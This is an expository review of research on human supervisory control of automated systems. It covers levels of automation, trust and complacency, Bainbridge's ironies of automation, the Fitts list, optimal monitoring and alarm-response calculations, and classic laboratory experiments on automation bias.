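# Human supervisory control of automated systems: research trends and open problems

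## What supervisory control is and how its study began

Supervisory control is a way of running a machine or process in which a person sets the goals and a computer controls it from moment to moment. The person monitors the work and steps in when something needs to change. Airline pilots spend most of a flight this way. Reactor operators and drivers of partly automated cars do much the same, as do people who give a job to an AI agent, a language-model system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. Research on how well people do this work began in the early 1960s. Most of it belongs to human factors, the discipline that studies the fit between people and equipment.

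Supervisory control lies between manual control and full automation, as an autopilot illustrates. To hold 10,000 feet by hand, a pilot compares the altimeter reading with the altitude she wants, moves the control column and reads the altimeter again. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, comparing and acting a control loop, and under manual control the pilot performs every step herself. With an autopilot, she dials in 10,000 feet and the autopilot measures and corrects the altitude many times a second. She still chooses the altitude, and she can change it or switch the autopilot off. Under full automation, the aircraft's computers would choose the altitude and no one could overrule them. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out. That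 definition covers both the autopilot and the fully automated aircraft, so distinguishing them requires another term.

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer and one of the field's founders, used "supervisory control" in a strict sense and a broad one. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the strict sense: one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators. An autopilot fits this definition. The broad sense also includes a computer that only condenses data into a summary display, such as a cockpit screen that merges several sensor readings into one picture, or that expands a short command into detailed actions without checking their results as it goes. Because the operator sees and acts through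 the computer in either case, she may be unable to tell whether it is checking its results. This matters when conditions change, since a system without feedback will keep executing a command that no longer fits.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and her staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less she has to involve herself in the details.

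### From sending movements to sending goals

The idea grew out of work on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, Sheridan traces the modern kind to Argonne National Laboratory in the 1940s, where Raymond Goertz developed arms for handling radioactive material inside a sealed "hot cell". At first, mechanical linkages copied the operator's hand movements. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television let the operator work from any distance.

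Space flight then introduced a delay between an operator's command and its visible result. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way between Earth and the moon, so an operator on Earth who moves an arm there sees it move some 2.6 seconds later. Earlier writers had supposed that this sort of delay would make remote manipulation impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested how delay affected the time needed for a simple task, and William Ferrell, Sheridan's doctoral student, went on to study more complex tasks. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell reported that most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a move, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next move.

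This "move-and-wait" strategy worked, and it made the effect of delay predictable. The operator makes each move open loop, with no feedback until the move is over, and then waits. If a task takes T seconds without delay and needs N waits, it takes roughly T + N × d seconds with a delay of d seconds. A job with ten waits takes an extra 26 seconds on the moon, which is tolerable. With a round-trip delay of twenty minutes, as to Mars, the same job takes more than three hours longer.

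Nobody can shorten d, but a designer can reduce N by giving the remote arm its own computer and touch sensors. The operator can then send "pick up the block" instead of a series of small movements, and the arm can sense and correct its own movements without the delay. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, proposed this arrangement for work on the moon and beyond, with a computer-controlled unit making limited decisions under supervision from Earth.

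An early test gave mixed results. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) simulated an arm on a PDP-1 computer at MIT. Operators turned two knobs to steer a pair of fingers on a screen to grip a block, carry it and set it down in a narrow hole. Working by hand without delay, three operators averaged 72 to 91 seconds. With a 12.8-second delay, they averaged 230 to 287 seconds.

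McCandlish then gave two of the operators three automatic routines that together could lift the block, find the hole and release the block into it. At the long delay, one operator's average number of commands fell from 24 to 16 and the other's from 30 or more to about 20. But the routines did not clearly save time. One operator was slower with them (286 seconds against 230), while the other took 207 seconds with them, against 260 and 210 in two sets of runs by hand. Without delay, the routines made the task take about 50% longer, which irritated both men. Still, both found the delayed task much easier with the routines and seemed less strained.

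McCandlish's experiment had only two operators and a block on a screen, so it is limited evidence, but later research reports some of the same effects. The operators at first assumed they only had to press switches, although the automated job still required them to judge distance and timing. The error counts gave some evidence that the routines made people more careless, though the difference was not statistically significant. The finding that automation slowed the work when there was no delay probably depends on the task. Sheridan writes in his own history that supervisory control has advantages even without delay, when an arm has to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or a dropped object.

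McCandlish described the change in the person's role as one from "operator" to "supervisor". Later researchers mostly kept the word operator for both.

### The five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Sheridan and Hennessy, who use "instruct" instead of "teach", arrange them as a cycle. A flight with an autopilot illustrates all five. The pilot first plans what the automation should do and when it should stop, such as which route to fly and where to begin the descent. She then teaches the computer the plan by entering the route and altitudes in a form it can execute. While the autopilot flies, she monitors whether the aircraft is doing what she intended and makes small changes to the settings. If that isn't enough, she intervenes, interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to fly by hand.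 Finally, she learns from the experience, perhaps that the autopilot performs poorly in gusts on a certain approach, and plans the next flight differently.

These functions repeat at different rates. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, interventions lead to new instructions over longer ones, and lessons inform planning over the longest. The work is more intermittent than manual control and more mental than physical. Unlike manual control, it also scales, because one person with one supervisory computer can direct many low-level controllers at once.

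The person's share of each function varies from system to system. Sheridan and Hennessy noted in 1984 that automatic safeguards in a nuclear plant respond to the most extreme faults, but the operators have to take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. They explained that a person was kept in charge partly because engineers could not write down the criteria for good control in unusual situations, and so could not program a computer to meet them. Computers can now do more than they could then, but this limitation explains why the operator's share of the work has tended to consist of the unusual cases.

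### Levels, stages and degree of automation

"Automated" covers a lot of ground, and researchers wanted a way to say how automated a system is. The best-known scale comes from a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It has ten levels, which later authors simplified into roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
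|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Presents the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
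| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose a flight computer detects a storm on the route. At level 3 it shows the pilot two or three detours. At level 5 it recommends one and flies it if she presses a button, and at level 6 it flies the detour after, say, thirty seconds unless she cancels. If she is busy or hasn't noticed, the aircraft therefore stays on course at level 5 but turns at level 6. From level 7 upwards the pilot has no say before the computer acts, and the levels differ mainly in what she finds out afterwards. The original table also listed the person's part at each level. The simplified version omits that column, which makes it easier to forget that the person has something to do at most levels.

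The scale deals mostly with who decides and who acts, so it is of little use for describing a weather radar, which gathers a great deal of information but decides nothing. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed that designers choose a separate level of automation, from none to full, for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

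One device can have quite different automation profiles depending on the task. Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, with the patient as the operator, is a good medical example. The first stage is highly automated because a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software automates the second by forecasting the glucose level. Between meals, many of these systems also set the insulin rate and pump the insulin without the patient's approval, so all four stages are highly automated. At meals, the patient typically estimates the carbohydrates and enters the figure, the software proposes a dose, and the pump delivers it after the patient confirms. Acquisition is then partly manual, and the choice of action drops to about level 5.

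Degree of automation combines the two scales. As Wickens uses the term in his part of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), the degree increases when the level is higher or the stage is later. A glucose sensor with an alarm therefore has a lower degree of automation than one whose software also recommends doses, which has a lower degree than a system that delivers doses without being asked. Degrees can be ranked but have no units, so one system cannot be called twice as automated as another. If one system has the higher level and the other has the later stage, ranking them requires a further judgment. Researchers also disagree about whether levels are a good guide for design. A rough order is still useful for comparing experiments that used different machines and tasks.

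### Trust, reliance and their failures

A second set of terms describes the operator. Trust is an attitude, her belief that the automation will help achieve a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the automation or following its advice. The two often go together, but a pilot who distrusts her autopilot may still leave it on because she is busy with other tasks. Calibration is how closely the operator's trust matches the automation's actual trustworthiness.

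Complacency means checking the automation less often than is warranted, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Automation bias is a related error in which the operator follows an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because of a warning message without checking the engine's gauges. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Workload is the mental demand of the task, which researchers measure with ratings, performance on a second task or bodily signals such as heart rate.

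Wickens connects several of these. In this account, complacency weakens the first part of situation awareness, because the operator stops noticing what is going on. Automation that chooses the actions weakens the second part, understanding, because people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions chosen for them. Workload falls because there is less to do. Hancock and colleagues include Wickens's own warning that this account may be too simple.

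Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted failures between people and automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and it includes complacency and automation bias. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is relying on automation too little. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

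False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of real faults and goes off in 1 percent of checks when there is no fault. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will eventually miss a real fault.

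Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, who automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job becomes whatever is left over, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had complained in 1983. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can also promote misuse and disuse. If they are right, some apparent operator errors originate in the system's design.

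### From plants and cockpits to cars and software

In 1984, the typical settings for research were aircraft, spacecraft, ships, chemical and power plants, and factory robots. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that year that designers knew how to lay out displays and controls, and how to analyse a person and a machine as a single control loop, but were "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer. Most early automation took over physical work. As computers spread, it moved into analysis and decisions, and from specialists' workplaces into everyday life. Drivers now supervise cars that steer themselves on parts of a route, usually without anything like a pilot's training. *Automation*, a chapter of a textbook on human-computer interaction, groups these cars with phone keyboards that complete phrases and software that suggests slide layouts. By the strict definition, a keyboard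 suggestion is not supervisory control, because the software suggests something and waits for the user. An AI agent that writes a program, tests it and revises it based on the results closes a control loop of its own, so its user has roughly the same role as a pilot who has set the autopilot to 10,000 feet.

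## Theory of the supervisor's task

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that supervising an automated system is often harder than doing the same work by hand, although it seems easier. Pilots who use an autopilot and programmers who use an AI agent both do this kind of supervision. Her five-page paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She ran no experiment for it, but later researchers have put considerable effort into testing the steps of her argument.

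### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient and would like to remove them from the system. These designers automate every task they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, which may have little in common except that nobody found a way to automate them. Bainbridge adds that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

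The operator of an automated system still has to check that it is working properly and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. When an experienced operator moves a temperature to a new level by hand, she makes few adjustments and the temperature settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the temperature swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control, so an expert who has spent long enough watching an automated plant may perform like the beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from her own corrections. She usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

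Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, much more than from lectures. Many operators of automated plants in 1983 had once run the process by hand and still drew on that experience, which their successors would not have.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. By the time they took over, they had in mind predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over from automation at a moment's notice has no time to prepare this way and must act on very little information.

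Monitoring is also difficult, even though the operator only has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies from around 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator log readings doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

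A further problem with monitoring is that the operator must check automation that the company installed because it does the job better than she does. If the computer considers more variables than she can, faster and by more exact criteria, she can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if it was not good enough to run the process. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That seems too strong, since checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A pilot who could not calculate the most efficient descent can still see a mountain in the way. Bainbridge's objection is stronger when the operator has no separate source of information, or when a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late.

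The better the automation, the less often operators step in and the less practice they get, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help only in part, because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies. She found it odd that companies drilled operators in following procedures and then relied on their intelligence when the procedures ran out. The job also affects morale, because it is boring but carries great responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

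Researchers can test several of these steps. If skill fades, pilots who rarely fly by hand should do it worse than pilots with recent practice, and studies of skill loss have examined this. If knowledge of the current state depends on being in control, operators who were only watching should be slower to diagnose a fault than those who were running the process when it began. If vigilance is the problem, people should be more likely to miss a fault the longer they watch and the rarer faults are. Former manual operators should also cope better than colleagues who never ran the plant by hand, but a clean comparison would be difficult because the two groups would also differ in age and general experience.

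Other steps are not predictions of this kind. Whether an operator can check a faster and better-informed computer is partly a matter of logic and depends on what information she has. The call for more training is a recommendation, and even if every prediction were true, a company might reasonably spend the money on automatic shutdown instead.

Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. Shutdown is no use for an aircraft in flight, and for failures that unfold within seconds she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought a plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, she suggested frequent simulator practice or a short spell of manual control in every shift. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault will hide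 it until it is beyond control. If the operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

The few experiments available to Bainbridge when she wrote "Ironies of Automation" (1983) did not show whether automation improves performance in general. In one, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

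### Dividing the work by comparing strengths

An alternative to automating everything possible is to give each task to whichever of the two does it better. In 1951 a group of American psychologists under Paul Fitts proposed a basis for doing so in a report on air navigation and traffic control. The Fitts list, as later researchers called it, has eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce. In shortened form they are:

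| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
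| Judgement | |

Designers who took the list literally would automate the tasks in the right-hand column and leave the others to people. Bainbridge objected that this leaves out how the person and the computer work together, and how the operator is to keep up her skill and motivation. Suppose a designer automates routine control because machines are good at routine, and leaves emergencies to the operator because people have better judgement. The operator acquired her judgement about this plant through routine control, so without that work she gradually loses the judgement that was the reason for leaving emergencies to her.

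Dekker and Woods made the point more generally in 2002. According to de Winter and Dodou, they denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, since automating one task changes what the person is good and bad at, often unexpectedly. They advised designing automation to be a good "team player" instead of asking who does what. An earlier critic, Jordan, granted in 1963 that the facts in such lists were correct but rejected the comparison itself, because once an engineer can describe a person's contribution in the terms used for machines, somebody can in principle build a machine to replace that person. Other critics noted that some tasks suit both people and machines, or neither, and that a sensible division may change from one minute to the next.

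De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory of which tasks end up automated. They argue that it is simple and roughly accurate, whereas the idea of automation as a team player is hard to prove wrong and doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function. Their complaint about vagueness seems fair, but it doesn't justify using the list as design advice, because a theory can describe how designers usually divide the work without showing that they divide it well. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

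The contents are also out of date. In 2011 the two defenders could write that people still handled inductive reasoning and improvisation in highly automated systems. An AI agent now does some of both when it finds out why its program failed and tries another approach. The 1951 report had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

That report also anticipated much of Bainbridge's argument. It urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. It predicted that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some of their manual skill, and it recommended giving operators active tasks to keep them alert. Later designers used the list much more than these warnings. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) saw little progress in more than sixty years on dividing roles between people and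 computers.

### How often to look

Judging how well operators monitor requires a standard for good monitoring. Operators cannot look at every display all the time, and a display that changes slowly needs fewer looks than one that changes fast. The sampling theorem from communication engineering can be used to calculate how many. If the fastest component of a signal repeats W times a second (a bandwidth of W hertz), an observer can reconstruct the signal from regular samples taken at least 2W times a second. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz therefore needs a look at least every five seconds.

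John Senders proposed in the 1960s that a person watching several instruments would glance at each one twice a second for every hertz of its bandwidth. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how he tested the idea. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The rate of glances at a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth, by 2.44 glances a second for each additional hertz, not far from the predicted 2.

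With six dials and five high-school students, Senders again found a straight line, but its slope was only 0.61. On that line, the slowest dial (0.03 hertz) received about 0.2 glances a second, more than three times the required rate, and the fastest (0.48 hertz) received about 0.47, roughly half the required rate. Senders suspected that people forget what a slow dial showed and look again. The students may also have read each pointer's speed along with its position, which cuts the required rate from 2W to W. That would explain why the fastest dial got so few glances, but it makes the extra glances at the slow dials even harder to explain.

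Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. They could also see what each pointer was doing when a student looked at it, which Senders could not. The students did not sample at regular intervals, and were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer at its limit as at one 45 degrees away. The slope of the line also depended on the layout of the dials. It was 1.00 in the layout that required the least eye movement, which had the fast dials in the middle, and 0.44 in the one that required the most. Overall, the students detected only about half of the limit crossings.

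The 2W rule is a standard for reconstructing a signal, but a supervisor only needs to find out in time whether to act. Carbonell's model of instrument monitoring is closer to this aim. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, so the best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk, which is the probability that it has crossed its limit multiplied by the severity of the consequences if it has.

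A single display is enough to show the trade-off. Suppose each look costs the operator an amount c, because it takes her away from other work. Faults arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, each one lasts until she sees it, and every second of delay costs k. If she looks every T seconds, looking costs her c/T per second. A fault waits T/2 seconds on average before she sees it, so delays cost λkT/2 per second. The sum of the two is smallest when

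T = √(2c / λk).

If the penalty is 1 unit for each look and 50 for each second of delay, and a fault arrives every 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours), the best interval between looks is 20 seconds. If the automation becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval becomes 200 seconds. A rational operator therefore looks less often when the automation rarely fails or when she is busy, because being busy raises the penalty for each look.

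Actual behaviour differs from such optima. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying quantity when both samples and prediction errors were penalised. Among other consistent departures from the best strategy, people avoided long intervals between samples even where these were best. Sampling too often is the opposite of complacency, but the task did not involve hours of watching a machine that almost never fails.

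Neville Moray, a psychologist who worked on monitoring, argued that missing a failure does not by itself prove that an operator was complacent. Accident investigators would have to show that she looked less often than the optimum. An operator who looks every 20 seconds, the optimal interval in the example, will still miss three out of four warnings that last five seconds. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, object that the term "complacency" blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

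The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A rational operator would also check the automated task less often under those conditions, so a drop in checking in a complacency experiment is not enough to show an error.

Moray's test is difficult to apply to real work. *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, notes that a supervisor's optimal sampling rate is very hard to define. Investigators will therefore seldom be able to prove complacency, or operators to disprove it. The entry also distinguishes sampling from detection. An operator may look at the right display and still not report a fault, depending on how clearly the fault stands out from normal variation and how much evidence she wants before acting.

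### When to act on an alarm

An alarm saves the operator from having to look all the time, but she still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Take the earlier alarm, which detects 99 percent of faults when one check in a thousand involves a fault, but let it sound falsely in 5 percent of the checks when nothing is wrong, instead of 1 percent. In 100,000 checks it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and give 4,995 false alarms, so the probability of a fault, given an alarm, is

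(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percent.

This is the base-rate problem, which Parasuraman and Riley accused designers of ignoring. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 percent to nearly 2 percent. When the alarm is silent, a fault is present in only about one check in 95,000.

Whether the operator should respond depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Call the cost of intervening when there is no fault C_false and the cost of not intervening when there is one C_miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a fault is p, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. She should intervene when

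p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a needless intervention counts as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of 99. The operator should then respond when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/100, or 1 percent. Given the alarm, the probability is 1.9 percent, so she should respond, even though she will be wrong 98 times out of 100. Her average loss per alarm is 0.98 if she responds and 1.92 if she doesn't. If a missed fault is a loss of only 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent, and she should ignore the same alarm. Her average loss is still 0.98 if she responds, but only 0.37 if she doesn't. The two choices are equally good when a missed fault is about 50 times as bad as a needless intervention. An observer who knows only that an operator ignores an alarm that is nearly always false can't tell whether she is making a mistake.

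Often she can also look for more evidence before deciding, a step people skip when they show automation bias. Suppose a gauge that doesn't share a sensor with the alarm reads abnormal in 90 percent of faults and in 10 percent of cases without one. An abnormal reading raises the probability of a fault to about 15 percent, and she should intervene under either set of costs. A normal reading lowers it to about 0.2 percent, and she should not intervene. Checking the gauge is worthwhile if it takes little time and effort and if she can safely delay responding to a fault while she does it.

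Designers can use similar reasoning to decide who should detect failures in the first place. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing a person and a machine by expected value, using the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes, and the prior probability of a failure. If one counts only the costs of errors, the expected cost per check is

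P(fault) × miss rate × C_miss + P(no fault) × false-alarm rate × C_false.

Suppose the machine in the example could intervene by itself whenever its alarm sounded, and that an operator watching without the alarm would miss 20 percent of faults but intervene needlessly in only 1 percent of checks. If a needless intervention counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, the average loss per check is 0.051 for the machine and 0.030 for the operator, so the operator is the better choice. The machine would be better if a miss counted more than about 210 times as much as a needless intervention. The Fitts list, which assigns each task to whichever of the two is better at it, can't settle this choice, because which one is better at detecting the fault depends on the relative losses.

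The 20 percent in that calculation is an assumption, and if Bainbridge is right, it will rise, because operators who almost never see a fault become worse at noticing one. If the operator misses 50 percent of faults, the average loss from her errors is 0.059 per check and the machine becomes the better choice. The equations don't determine whether the true figure is 20 or 50 percent, or how fast it rises over a shift or over years of quiet operation. Workload, trust, vigilance and boredom might explain a rise. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023), researchers understand these conditions qualitatively but find them hard to define precisely or measure directly. Engineers can measure an alarm's false-alarm rate by running it on a healthy plant, but to learn how often operators miss a failure, researchers have to watch them work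 for long periods in which failures are nearly as rare as they would be on the job.

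## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and automated advice

Experiments with realistically rare failures are expensive. If a fault occurs every 10,000 seconds on average, a hundred people who each watch for an hour will see about 36 faults in total, and most will see none. Laboratory researchers have therefore usually made their automation fail every few minutes. This gives them enough failures to count, but it also repeatedly reminds participants that the automation can fail, which should make them less complacent than operators whose equipment almost always works.

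### A computer that misses some faults

The best-known experiments on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), tested 40 people on a flight simulation that ran on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

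Each participant had three tasks in separate windows. Participants always did two of them by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task, which a computer mostly handled, was to monitor four moving pointers for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters had told participants that the computer was not completely reliable, and had instructed them to supervise it but focus on the other two tasks.

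For half of the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. Both halves therefore had to find the same average number of faults that the computer missed, and differed only in whether its reliability changed.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but after about 20 minutes the constant group was doing much worse. Over the whole period with automation, people in the variable group detected about 82 percent of the faults that the computer missed, against about 33 percent in the constant group. The gap opened largely because the variable group improved while the constant group stayed low, although writers often describe it as a decline over time. Both groups had detected most faults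 when they practised the task by hand, so the constant group was performing well below its ability. Person and computer together caught about 95 percent of all faults in the variable condition and about 81 percent in the constant one.

The constant group missed faults without doing measurably better at tracking or fuel management. This is evidence against Moray's argument that a rational operator checks less when she has other work to do, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody told the participants how serious a missed fault was compared with a tracking error, and without that information there is no optimum to compare them with.

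Surprisingly, people whose computer missed seven faults per block detected about the same share of those faults as people whose computer missed two. The researchers concluded that the steadiness of the automation mattered more than its reliability. But each of these subgroups had only six people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Their explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment": people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. The results fit this idea, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a block with seven missed faults, straight after a block with two, is a conspicuous reminder to look at the pointers.

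For the last 20 minutes the computer detected no faults. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the variable group. Bainbridge had predicted that people would do badly when they had to take over, partly because their skills would have faded. Faded skills can hardly be the reason here, because the participants had done the same task well by hand only a few sessions earlier.

In a second experiment, people only monitored the pointers, and they detected the computer's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks to do, at least over half an hour.

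### Rarer failures and longer watches

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to realistic failure rates by letting the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who had several tasks to do were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. This is closer to the vigilance problem Bainbridge had in mind. However, the design yields little data, because each participant supplies a single yes or no. If ten out of twenty people notice the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent.

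Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They had no steering or fuel management to distract them, so the result seems to conflict with the good performance of people who only had to watch pointers in the 1993 experiment. The likely reason is that the drivers' task required harder judgements. They had to decide whether another vehicle was in a dangerous position, whereas a pointer that has shifted from the middle of its scale is easy to recognise. Vigilance generally fades faster when the judgement is hard. People can therefore miss failures because they have other work to do or because they must make difficult judgements over a long period.

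After noticing that automation has failed, an operator still has to take over the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend or make decisions. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. People who had kept more control over the decisions before the failure lost less awareness.

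Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is given a route can read the information without working out what it means, which they would have to do to choose a route themselves. The experiment supports one of the testable steps in Bainbridge's argument, that people who were only watching will be slower to take over. It doesn't show what happens after months of watching. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade much or for an operator to see the automation work correctly for a long time, and both would probably make taking over harder.

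### Missing advice and wrong advice

The computer in the 1993 experiment could fail only by overlooking a fault, but an aid that gives advice can also recommend the wrong action. A person makes an omission error when she fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not mention it, and a commission error when she follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka details in her NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. While tracking a target with a joystick, they had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and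 the others had only the gauges and the map. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid said nothing about six of the events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The average student scored as follows:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
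| Aid is silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events on which it was silent, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and only one never followed any. The 6.0 in the last column is true by definition, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

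The bottom row of the table gets less attention than the well-known percentages. It shows that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the others, so they did better with it overall. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how bad the new errors are. A net gain of about five correct responses would not justify the aid if one of its wrong instructions were to shut down a healthy engine.

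The aid alerted the students to 94 percent of events, but they guessed that the figure was only 81 percent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so excessive faith in the aid does not obviously explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was stronger for commission errors (0.66) than for omission errors (0.44). These answers come from a questionnaire given after the task, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

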